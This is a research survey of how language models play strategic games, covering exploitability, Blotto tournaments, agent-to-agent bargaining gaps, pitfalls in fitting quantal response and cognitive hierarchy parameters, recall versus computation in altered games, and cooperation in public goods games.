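A player exploits an opponent by finding a pattern in its play and choosing the best response to that pattern. In the 11–20 game, for example, a player earns a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one less than the other player. If the other player is at level 1 and always requests 19, the best response is to request 18.

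| Your request | You earn | The other player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (level 0) | 20 | 39 |
| 19 (level 1) | 19 | 19 |
| 18 (level 2) | 38 | 19 |
| 17 (level 3) | 17 | 19 |
| Equilibrium mix | 19.75 on average | 20 on average |

A player who thinks exactly one step further than the opponent earns 38, but one who thinks two steps further earns only 17, less than a player who doesn't think about the opponent. The player two steps ahead, here a level-3 player, reasons correctly from a false belief about the opponent, and more computation will not help unless it also revises that belief.

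The equilibrium mix, which spreads requests over 15 to 20, earns about half as much as the best reply, but it limits the other player to an average of 20, whatever they request. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, limiting the opponent's earnings also protects your own, so an equilibrium strategy cannot be exploited. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each action a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone.

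It also breaks even against someone who always plays rock, whom paper would beat every time. But a player who switches to always playing paper will lose every round once the opponent notices and plays scissors. If a win pays 1 and a loss costs 1, the exploitability of always playing paper is 1, and that of the even mix is 0. (In some larger zero-sum games, equilibrium play does profit from bad moves by the opponent, but usually less than a best response would.)

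Language models may be easy to exploit in games like the 11–20 game. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that models that mentioned the equilibrium mix still settled on one request or a few, and others went straight to conspicuous numbers such as 11, 19 or 20. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 0.75, which makes a model's word choices more random, barely changed this. An opponent who had seen a model's earlier requests could undercut its usual one.

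### Colonel Blotto

In the Colonel Blotto game, two players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields. The larger force wins each battlefield, and the player who wins more battlefields wins the game. An opponent who knows a player's allocation can beat it.

*Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-70B, now a very old model, on this game unaided. The model favored allocations that left battlefields empty, and its two most common choices left two empty, which made winning impossible. Prompting it to reason about the opponent first helped somewhat. The paper describes such play as easily exploitable, but the measured exploitability was low because the model chose almost at random, which gives an opponent little to exploit but doesn't win much either.

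The researchers then built three algorithms in which the model proposes replies to earlier strategies and a program decides which to keep:

- Best-response iteration replies only to the latest strategy, as a level-k player does.
- Fictitious play replies to an even mix of all the earlier strategies, which is closer to a cognitive hierarchy.
- A response oracle replies to the equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies found so far.

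Best-response iteration produced the highest payoffs in some rounds, but its strategies cycled every three rounds. Each new strategy beat the previous one but could lose to the one before that. In Blotto, best-response iteration had an exploitability of 1, so an opponent who knew its current strategy would always win. Fictitious play reduced this to 0.22 and the response oracle to 0.27. In an all-pay auction, the oracle's exploitability was 0.059, compared with about 0.64 for the other two methods. More rounds of reasoning made play safer only when the algorithm responded to earlier opponents as well as the latest one.

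In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran a Blotto tournament between people and more recent language models. Each entry divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and played every other entry. People submitted 207 entries, and 26 models supplied another 207. People took the top ten places.

The researchers measured an entry's depth by how many states it gave up to strengthen the rest. An equal split, with about 11 trips to each state, gives up none. Among people, entries with five strong states and four weak ones (level 4) scored about 44 points more than equal splits, at one point per win. Neither shallower nor deeper entries had a significant advantage. Nearly half of people's entries had five strong states, compared with 19 percent of the models'. Equal splits made up 7 percent of people's entries and 27 percent of the models'.

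Average scores differed widely between models. The published scores imply that the average human entry earned about 238 points and the average model entry about 175. But four reasoning models beat the human average, namely Gemini 2.5 Pro (which averaged 294), Grok 4 (291), GPT-5 (277) and o3 (268). Reasoning wasn't sufficient to beat it, since the thinking version of Qwen3-Next-80B averaged only 111.

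### Bargaining between unequal agents

Stronger models also get better deals when trading real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in an office marketplace. In two of the four parallel runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus on average earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 in one run, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another.

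People with weaker agents mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. Participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also reports that users of less capable agents lost significant amounts of money to stronger agents in simulated consumer sales. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models conduct 9,840 supply-chain negotiations. Models in the weakest tier accepted contracts that would lose their own side money in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent or less for the middle and top tiers.

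Once agents are good enough to avoid such contracts, capability is a less reliable guide to who gains. Liang and Xu found that a model's developer was a better predictor than its capability rank of which side would get more of the surplus. Qwen's top model, though highly capable, was the weakest seller against models from other developers.

Understanding the opponent better doesn't necessarily produce a better deal either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave one side information about what the other wanted. The informed agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably gain from knowing them. They often offered what the other side valued without asking for something they valued in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models conceded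 more when they had a good alternative and plenty of time than when they had neither, the reverse of what a textbook bargainer would do.

The largest set of bargaining data gives only weak support to the same conclusion. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, collected 298,357 games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion played by agents that combined fixed rules with Claude Sonnet 5. They tested whether agents do better when their policy can use a structured description of the interaction so far. In live play, the estimated gain was 2.5 percentile points in bargaining and 1.9 in negotiation, but these estimates are based on 38 and 100 games and are consistent with no gain or a loss. The study also doesn't compare stronger models with weaker ones, so it can't show how much a weaker agent loses.

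None of these bargaining studies isolates the effect of reasoning. Opus and Haiku differ in size and training as well as in how well they reason, and part of Opus's advantage may have come from opening with higher prices. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and sold it for $35. To isolate reasoning, an experiment would need to give two copies of one model different reasoning budgets and have them bargain with each other. The results also come from agents bargaining with agents, so we can't infer from them how a person would fare against a strong agent.

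Telling a weaker agent to bargain harder probably won't compensate for its weakness. In Anthropic's marketplace, instructions to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given their agents. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how an agent can defend its client without crushing the other side. For the users most at risk, Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that a contract is profitable before the agent accepts it. This would prevent losses, but not profitable deals that are worse than a stronger agent would have reached.

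## Measuring noise in model choices

An agent that replies badly to an opponent may have misjudged that opponent, pursued a different goal or made an error. In quantal response models, the parameter lambda represents how precise an agent's choices are. If reasoning removes errors, lambda should rise when a language model reasons. The studies that have estimated lambda for language models don't settle whether it rises, because the estimate also depends on payoff units, sampling temperature, assumptions about beliefs and goals, and how researchers handle missing answers.

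### Depth and precision in 13 games

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 13 small games in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, collecting 30 replies per model per game. They fitted the version of truncated quantal response equilibrium in which lambda = γ × k, so each fit produces a depth (tau) and a precision per step (γ).

Three early reasoning models led on depth. Counting ties, o3-mini had the highest tau in seven games, o1-preview in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. The table gives tau followed by γ for three of the baseline games. It omits R1's γ because the published rows for R1 and DeepSeek-V3 appear to be switched.

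| | Competitive game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.74 / 0.06 | 2.80 / 5.00 | 0.14 / 5.00 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 / 1.48 | 3.55 / 5.00 | 3.35 / 5.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 / – | 3.55 / – | 2.72 / – |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 / 1.49 | 0.60 / 0.00 | 1.67 / 0.85 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.13 / 0.00 | 3.39 / 0.00 | 1.33 / 5.00 |

The reasoning models are not consistently more precise. In the competitive game, o3-mini has almost the same γ as GPT-4o, and o1-preview has a much lower one. That game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so a low γ isn't necessarily a fault. A model that randomized as equilibrium requires would also look noisy.

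The depth estimates are also hard to interpret. The highest tau in the study is 4.74, for o1-preview in the competitive game. But when Jia and colleagues read the leading models' reasoning, they found that o1-preview almost always looked for the row whose worst outcome was least bad, which requires no prediction of what the opponent will do.

### Why depth and precision are hard to separate

The same choices can come from deep but noisy players or from shallow but precise ones. Suppose one of two actions always pays 1 point more than the other, and a model chooses it in 24 of 30 replies. If γ is very high, only the level-0 players, who choose at random, make mistakes. The error rate is then e^(−tau)/2, and a tau of 0.92 gives the observed 20 percent. A tau of 3 with a γ of 0.54 also gives 20 percent, so this one frequency can't determine both parameters. The baseline dilemma and stag hunt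 have the same problem because they are symmetric and have only two actions.

At γ = 0, players at every level choose at random, so every value of tau fits equally well. The γ of GLM-4, a small open-weight model, rounds to zero in 12 of the 13 games, so its tau values in those games are meaningless. In one game with uncertain payoffs, o1-preview, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus share the highest tau, 4.23, but their γ is also zero, so their estimates, taken literally, describe random choice.

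High values of tau are also sensitive to single mistakes. With a high γ, two mistakes in 30 replies give a tau of 2.0 and one mistake gives 2.7. With no mistakes, tau has no finite estimate. In both games where players are unsure which payoff matrix applies, a model can reach the top score without thinking about the other player, because the same action is dominant under either matrix.

The estimates for o1-preview imply that it cooperated about 43 percent of the time in the dilemma, where the fitted model counts all cooperation as error. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* found that o1 defected in almost every round, so the result may depend on the prompt or the version of o1.

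Jia and colleagues fitted each game separately. Fitting one tau and one γ to several games at once would help to tell the two parameters apart, as would using games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different action.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and personas

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), includes the prompts. The baseline prompt instructed models to maximize their own number and reply without any thinking. Reasoning models could still reason before replying, so the baseline comparison mixes the effect of reasoning with other differences between models.

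The researchers also tested 13 of the models with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the competitive game, Claude 3 Opus's tau rose from 1.13 to 4.26, while GPT-4o's fell from 1.54 to 0.51. Across all games, tau rose in 81 of the 166 cases that had estimates both with and without these prompts, and fell in 85. Jia and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting has no consistent benefit. The estimates are fragile, so many of these changes may be noise in the fitting. The comparison also covers only depth, so it can't show whether reasoning made choices more precise.

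Longer reasoning was not associated with greater depth either. R1 used about 11,000 tokens per reply in the competitive game, where its estimated depth (tau) was 0.08, and about 1,800 in the stag hunt, where its tau was 3.55. Harder games may cause both longer reasoning and lower tau estimates, so this doesn't show that thinking longer made R1 play worse.

In another test, the models had to imagine a person with a given age, sex, religion and other traits. Compared with a male persona, a female one raised tau by 0.27 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Claude 3 Opus. Such shifts are weak evidence for the risk of bias that Jia and colleagues see in them. For the 13 models outside the DeepSeek family, they estimated 286 effects and marked 14 as significant at the 5 percent level, about as many as chance alone would produce. The models also had to consider the person's risk preferences. Since the fit assumes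 that players are indifferent to risk, a model imitating a cautious person could appear to have changed its depth of reasoning.

### Payoff units

A fitted lambda also depends on the units of the payoffs. Suppose a player chooses the better action 73 percent of the time when it is worth 10 points more than the alternative. This requires lambda × 10 = 1, so lambda is 0.1. If a researcher divides all the payoffs by ten and the player behaves as before, the gap shrinks to 1 point and the fitted lambda rises to 1.

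Comparing raw γ values across games with different prizes can be misleading. In Jia and colleagues' competitive games, GPT-4o's γ falls from 4.08 to 1.49 to 0.60 as the largest prize rises from 3 to 10 to 20. Multiplying each γ by the largest prize gives 12.2, 14.9 and 11.9, so nearly all of the fall comes from the units rather than from more careless play at higher stakes. Rescaling doesn't explain every difference, since the same calculation for o3-mini gives 3.9, 14.8 and 11.9.

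Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, withdraw their earlier study's comparison of models' lambda values with human ones and warn against comparing lambda across payoff scales. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, identifies the same limit in individual decisions, where choices reveal the product of a player's sensitivity and differences in utility, but not the sensitivity by itself.

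Rescaling the estimates afterwards assumes that a model behaves the same way at every payoff scale. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares the risky choices of reasoning and conversational models, uses payoffs from single digits to thousands. However, its three basic gambles also differ in their probabilities, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

### Missing answers recorded as choices

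Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study covers 1,855 games between seven models, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. Hidden reasoning counted toward that limit. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-mini often used up the whole allowance before they answered, and the software silently filled in a fixed action. Kimi K2 was the worst affected:

| Game | Action the software filled in | What it looked like | Share of Kimi K2's moves |
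|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | The lowest possible claim | A player who never bluffs | 99.5% |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defect | A player who exploits cooperators | 78% |
| Sealed-bid auction | Half the item's value to the bidder | A perfect equilibrium bidder | 88.8% |

The correction retracts the study's original claims that Kimi K2's defections in the dilemma were strategically timed and that its lambda was 1.10. The missing answers also distorted the results of models that always answered, because their ratings included games against opponents whose moves the software had made up.

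A token limit particularly distorts comparisons involving reasoning models because it removes the most answers from the models that reason the most. If researchers raised the reasoning effort and kept the limit fixed, they could easily mistake the missing answers for evidence that reasoning makes a model defect. Excluding the missing answers only partly fixes this, because the remaining answers come from the occasions when the model reasoned briefly. A limit of 1,024 tokens is far too low for some models. In Jia and colleagues' three baseline games, o1-preview always used at least 2,431 tokens.

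### Predicting bluffs without game theory

Even with complete answers, a fitted lambda may be weak evidence about strategy. In the bluffing game, each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and sets a threshold for challenging the other player's claim. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who makes a false accusation loses 2 and the other player gains 2. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players who draw 1 or 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest. The bluffing rate among players who draw 1, 2 or 3 is therefore two-thirds.

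The researchers fitted several models of behavior to 70 percent of the games and used them to predict bluffs in the rest. For all five language models with usable data, the language model's own average bluffing rate predicted its choices at least as well as every equilibrium and quantal response model. A constant rate of two-thirds did about as well for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, whose own rates were 73 and 63 percent. But the equilibrium failed to predict when they would bluff. Haiku bluffed about half the time when it drew 1 and 88 percent of the time when it drew 3, although an equilibrium player never bluffs on a 3.

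A fixed bluffing rate contains no payoffs or beliefs about the opponent, so its success undermines the idea that lambda was measuring strategic calculation. It doesn't prove that the models ignored payoffs. The researchers' lambda estimates still use payoffs from the first version of the study, which differ from those in the prompts. This mismatch may partly explain why quantal response predicted so poorly.

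In the repeated dilemma, lambda is misleading because the assumed goal is wrong. Six models with usable data cooperated at least 85 percent of the time, but all six had a lambda of 0, which means random choice. Quantal response can't produce a cooperation rate above one half when defecting has the higher assumed payoff, so a lambda of 0 is the closest fit.

### Temperature and repeated answers

Lambda is also confounded with temperature. A model scores each possible next token and samples it with probability proportional to e^(score / T), where T is the temperature. This is the quantal response formula with 1/T in place of lambda. If a model replies with a single letter for its action, and its scores for the letters are c times the actions' expected payoffs, its fitted lambda will be c/T. Halving the temperature then doubles the fitted lambda, even though the model's scores haven't changed.

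The relation is looser when a model reasons first. Temperature then affects every token of its reasoning, and once the reasoning is finished, the final letter may be almost certain at any ordinary temperature. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had Claude Haiku play the bluffing game at four temperatures from 0.3 to 1 and saw no clear trend in its bluffing rate, but ten games at each temperature are too few to rule one out. Helzner varied the temperature of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and on bets with unknown odds. The models' sensitivity to expected utility changed with temperature in two of the four combinations of model and task.

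A spread of choices also means something different for a model than for a group of people. When Nagel's students named different numbers, each may have been sure of their own, and the spread came from differences between students. Thirty replies from one model to one prompt are repeated draws from a single distribution. A cognitive hierarchy treats these replies as if they came from a population of mixed types, which can misdescribe even a consistent model. If a model always thinks exactly two steps, a hierarchy with tau = 2 assigns 14 percent of its replies to level 0 and 27 percent to level 1. So when Jia and colleagues found that six models scored above people in one game, they were comparing a population's average depth with how often single models repeat themselves.

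Repeating one prompt also misses variation due to wording. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 percent of the time with Pechon-Elkins and Chun's original instructions and about two-thirds of the time with two rewordings that described the same payoffs. Claude Haiku stayed near 59 percent with all three versions.

Reasoning may make a model more consistent without making it more sensitive to payoffs. In Foster's letter task, which had no payoffs, Qwen3.8 became more predictable when it reasoned first. The same consistency in a game would raise the fitted lambda whenever the action the model usually chose happened to have the higher payoff. A cleaner test would vary the payoff gap between two actions against an opponent whose behavior is fixed and known. It would measure how quickly errors disappear as the gap grows, with reasoning on and off.

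## Recalled answers and computed ones

A model that gives the equilibrium answer every time may have worked it out or remembered it. The prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors appear with their solutions in many textbooks, so a model trained on that text could know the answers without being able to derive them. Memory helps little in most real pricing or bargaining problems, because nobody has published a solution for those exact payoffs.

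Earlier results are mixed on whether models recall their answers or compute them. Most of the models Kader and Lee tested lost their apparent depth of reasoning when the guessing game's target changed to four-thirds of the average, but those Zhang and Sarkar tested handled 11–20 games with unfamiliar numbers well. Researchers can test for recall more directly with random games or with familiar games with changed payoffs.

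### Games without names

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, generated random two-player zero-sum games and gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, nothing but the payoffs. The model had to propose a mixed strategy for each player. The researchers scored the pair of strategies by its exploitability, which here means the total that the players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other stayed put:

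exploitability = Row's payoff from best-responding to Column − Row's payoff when Column best-responds to Row

They divide this by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs. An equilibrium scores 0, and anything below 0.10 counts as a success.

Take this game, in which each cell gives Row's payoff and Column tries to keep it low:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
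| Row plays Top | 5 | 6 |
| Row plays Bottom | 7 | 4 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Row earns 7 − 2p against Left and 4 + 2p against Right. These payoffs are equal at p = 3/4. By the same method, Column should play each action half the time. Row then earns 5.5, and still does if only one player switches strategy, so the exploitability is 0.

If a model proposes Top and Right with certainty, Row earns 6 and cannot improve on it, but Column could cut Row's payoff to 5 by switching to Left. The total gain is 1, and dividing it by 6 (twice the payoff gap of 3) gives 0.17, a failure. If the model instead proposes an even mix for both players, Row's best payoff is 5.5 and Column can hold Row to 5 by always playing Right. The score is 0.08, a success. The threshold is fairly loose, since a default answer of 50–50 can pass.

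Nie and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B scored 100% on textbook games. The table gives its success rates, in percent, on 50 random games of each size, along with those of two simple rules and a version of the model they trained on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games.

| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B shown three solved examples | 10 | 2 | 0 | – |
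| Always mix evenly | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always pick the action with the best worst case | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Trained on small games, best of four answers | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| Trained on small games, first answer only | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |

The model did much worse than a rule that never mixes strategies. That rule does well on small games because about two-thirds of random 2×2 games have an equilibrium in pure strategies. Giving the model solved examples lowered its success rate. Nie and colleagues suggest it may have copied the form of the examples without the method.

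This is good evidence that a small model can know famous solutions without being able to solve similar games on the spot. It is weak evidence about reasoning models, because the model had to reply with only a strictly formatted list of probabilities, which left no room for written working. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, followed the format in only 8 percent of its replies, so its near-zero scores don't measure its ability to solve games. The scoring was also generous, since a game counted as solved if any of four answers passed. Qwen3.5-9B solved none of the 5×5 games on its first answer.

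The named games may also have been easier. Nie and colleagues mention earlier benchmarks built on the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, which all have equilibria in pure strategies. Naming an action in one of these games takes less calculation than finding the right probabilities for a random matrix.

The trained model seems to have learned an approximate method. Its scores barely changed when the researchers reordered the rows and columns, added a constant to the payoffs, or multiplied them all by the same positive number. The researchers also hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 ones by adding actions that a player could rule out as worse than the originals. The model solved 95 percent of these, compared with 1 percent of ordinary random 12×12 games. It had evidently learned to discard bad actions, but it could rarely solve a large game in which most actions matter.

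### Familiar games with changed payoffs

A model that relies on memory should keep giving the familiar answer after the payoffs change. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with eight models and model settings, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on and off. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, beating rock with paper earns 3 points, and every other win still earns 1.

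The equilibrium is no longer an even mix. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the expected payoffs are:

- Rock: s − 3p
- Paper: 3r − s
- Scissors: p − r

All three expected payoffs must be equal, and in this game they must be 0, so r = p and s = 3r. Players should choose rock and paper 20 percent of the time each, and scissors 60 percent. Although the bigger prize affects only rock and paper, players should choose scissors more often, because otherwise paper would be too profitable.

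Georgousis and colleagues found that many models stayed close to an even mix. An opponent who noticed this could always play paper and win an average of two-thirds of a point per round. The even mix, which is the remembered answer, scores 0.11 in this game by Nie and colleagues' measure and narrowly fails.

The models' near-zero scores against each other don't by themselves show recall, because two players at the new equilibrium would also average zero. The action frequencies are better evidence. The researchers treat a shift toward the higher-paying actions as a sign that a model has adapted, but a model that switched to paper because it can win 3 points would be moving away from the equilibrium, much as Row players do in the lopsided pennies game when their own prize rises.

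The same study turned a 16-round prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B almost always earned the maximum of 96 points against copies of themselves. Georgousis and colleagues take this as evidence that these models responded to the new incentives. But the same models cooperated in every round of the original dilemma, so they could have reached 96 without responding to the new incentives at all.

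Claude Sonnet 4 is more informative because it played the two games differently. The table shows its average scores with the direct prompt against three differently prompted copies of itself. Constant mutual defection earns 32 points in either game.

| | Prisoner's dilemma (mutual cooperation earns 64) | Stag hunt (mutual cooperation earns 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 44 | 71 |
| Thinking on | 33 | 71 |

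With thinking on, the model defected almost throughout the dilemma but still often cooperated in the stag hunt. We would expect this if thinking helped it work out the incentives in each game. However, each pairing ran only five times, and the stag hunt scores varied widely. The paper also reports a 50-token output limit for all models, so it is unclear how much they could reason.

Models may also reproduce human play recorded in their training data. In the lopsided pennies game, Foster's reasoning models chose Top about as often as Goeree and Holt's human subjects, so they might have been repeating that experiment's result. Their written reasoning gives little evidence of this. The word "equilibrium" appeared in 99.6 percent of 2,880 replies from Qwen3.8, and a mention of the Goeree and Holt study appeared in 0.1 percent. Recall is still possible, because a model can reproduce a result without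 naming its source.

### Current reasoning models on new games

The strongest current models do not share the failures of small ones. The 2×2 game in the worked example above comes from *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), in which xAI's Grok set the two columns' payoffs equal and found the correct mix of 3/4 and 1/4. This is only one example, but games that researchers generated from scratch provide broader evidence.

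*GENSTRAT* uses a program to invent card games with betting, hidden cards and changing rules. Because the games are new, a model can't have memorized their solutions, but it may legitimately use general knowledge about strategy. On the 27 games the researchers could solve, five frontier models broke even with the equilibrium on average, while the three weakest models lost about 0.9 chips per deal. The researchers also checked individual moves for regret, meaning the chips a move gives up if both players follow the equilibrium afterwards. 99.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's moves had no regret.

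This test is easier in one respect than stating an equilibrium. Every action in the equilibrium mix has zero regret, so a model can score perfectly without producing the right probabilities. In matching pennies, for example, both actions always pass.

One of the generated games shows that some models can calculate the probabilities too. It has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know which of them holds the queen. The player without the queen should always bet with the king and bluff with the jack 9/13 of the time. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both derived this solution in their written reasoning, and they are very unlikely to have seen that number given for this game before.

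GPT-6 Astra still did worse than average in this game. It bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time, and lost six chips per bluff. Its calculation was correct for an equilibrium opponent, but it was wrong to treat Llama as one.

*GENSTRAT* also compares low and high thinking effort within the same model, on identical deals against the same opponents. High effort earned more in all four model families, by 0.06 chips per game for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.19 for GPT-5.4, 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the Gemini 3.1 Pro gain is statistically significant, and it rests on three games. Because the games are new, a real gain cannot come from remembering their solutions. But the models played against other language models, so they may have earned the extra chips without playing closer to equilibrium.

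Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, used all 144 games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Only a few of these games are famous, so a model cannot do well by knowing just those. As the games became more complex, three non-reasoning models chose the game-theoretic answer less often, and their rate fell about as steeply as people's. The rate for GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model, stayed near the maximum and fell much less. GPT-OSS also differs from the other models in architecture and training, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation.

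Ferraz and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activations and trained simple classifiers on them. The classifiers could identify which action the model's own payoffs favored against an opponent choosing at random, but not which action the opponent's payoffs favored. This suggests that the models represented their own payoffs in the game they were given, although they may not use this information when they choose an action.

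The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 made almost identical choices. But after the researchers controlled for the payoffs themselves, a stronger internal payoff signal predicted the choice only in the instruction-tuned version. The same choices can therefore come from different internal processes, so choices alone can't fully establish whether a model calculated. The GPT-OSS recordings began only after the model had finished reasoning, so they don't show how it reached its decisions.

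### Levels that stay fixed across rounds

A model may also remember a general way of playing a type of game, and Teo argues that Qwen 2.5 does this. Besides the guessing games, he ran a public goods game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token a player puts into a shared pot gives 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Each contributed token therefore gives the group a net gain of 0.6 tokens but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off, so a textbook optimizer contributes nothing.

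Teo tested 360 configurations, combining six model sizes, five temperatures, two levels of compression, base and instruction-tuned versions, and three framings of the game. Human contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Contributions fell in only a few configurations, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model with a competitive framing.

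The larger model responded more strongly to other players' contributions. When the prompt stated the other players' average contribution, the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its own by only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens for each extra token in that average. The 32-billion-parameter model raised its own by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, close to the range for people who contribute more when others do. Size had no clear effect on first-round contributions.

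Teo concludes from these results that the models retrieve a level of play that suits the category of game and keep it, without updating their beliefs as the rounds go on. The flat contributions support this less than they seem to, because each group consisted of copies of one model. If all four contribute 10 tokens, each sees the others contributing 10 and learns nothing that would justify a change. Mixing the copies with scripted players who contribute less each round would better test whether the models update.

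Behavior in the last round gives stronger evidence. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it did respond to the kind of game. But when the prompt announced the final round, it kept contributing as before at all but one temperature. A player using backward induction would have stopped, unless it cared about the others' earnings. Frontier models do defect in last rounds, and Teo suggests this ability may appear only in models larger than the ones he tested.

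Qwen 2.5 is an old family of models without built-in reasoning. As in the guessing games, Teo varied size but not reasoning, so these results can't show whether a model that thinks longer would start to update its beliefs or look ahead to the last round.

### Testing recall as effort rises

Georgousis and colleagues compared famous games with altered ones, but they varied reasoning only by switching thinking on or off. A fuller test would raise one model's reasoning effort in several steps, to see whether its answers move from the remembered strategy to the correct one. Rock-paper-scissors would suit such a test, because the remembered answer and the correct one can differ:

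| Version of the game | Remembered answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual name and payoffs | One-third each | One-third each |
| Usual payoffs, with actions called A, B and C | One-third each, if the model recognizes the game | One-third each |
| Usual name, but paper wins 3 from rock | One-third each | 20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors |
| Random 3×3 payoffs and no name | None | Different for every game |

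A model that relies on recall alone should do well on the first version at any effort and keep answering one-third in the third version. If extra effort only helps a model recognize disguised games, its score should rise on the second version but not on the last two. If effort helps it calculate, its scores on the last two should also rise. Changing the prize from 3 to 5 would also test whether a model had merely memorized the altered game, because the correct share of scissors would then be 5/7, or about 71 percent.

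The prompt should ask for probabilities instead of a single move, since a model can calculate the right mix and still fail to play it. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the same gap between calculation and play that Foster found. The test should also let the model finish reasoning before giving a formatted answer, count missing answers separately, and withhold code tools that could solve the game for it. Larger random games would then show how the effort a model needs grows with the size of the calculation.

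## Cooperation in one-shot dilemmas and public goods games

Early reasoning models cooperated less than similar models that answered directly, often by a wide margin. This looks like a step toward the textbook optimizer, which never cooperates in the games where this happened. But reasoning may also change which goal a model pursues when the prompt doesn't state one, and some models withhold help even when they gain nothing by it.

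In the public goods game that Teo used, four players each have 20 tokens, and a contributed token costs its giver 0.6 and creates 1.6 for the group. If you contribute everything or nothing, you earn:

| | The other three contribute everything | The other three contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| You contribute 20 | 32 | 8 |
| You contribute 0 | 44 | 20 |

Contributing nothing always earns a player 12 tokens more than contributing everything, so it is the dominant action. If everyone contributes nothing, each player ends up with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would get if everyone contributed fully.

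An agent with a goal other than maximizing its own payoff can contribute without making a mistake. Each token it contributes reduces its own payoff by 0.6 tokens and gives the other three players a total of 1.2, so it should contribute everything if it values a token for them more than half as much as a token for itself. Near that threshold, a small change in how much it values others' payoffs can switch its best contribution from 20 tokens to 0.

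### Direct answers and written steps

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave GPT-4o an all-or-nothing public goods game. Each of four players either keeps 100 points or puts them into a project that doubles all contributions and splits them evenly. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, so a player always earns 50 more by keeping the points than by contributing them.

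GPT-4o cooperated in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 percent when it had to write fifteen steps of reasoning first. Cooperation had already fallen by about 60 percent at five or six steps, so longer reasoning had little further effect. In another test, asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7 percent.

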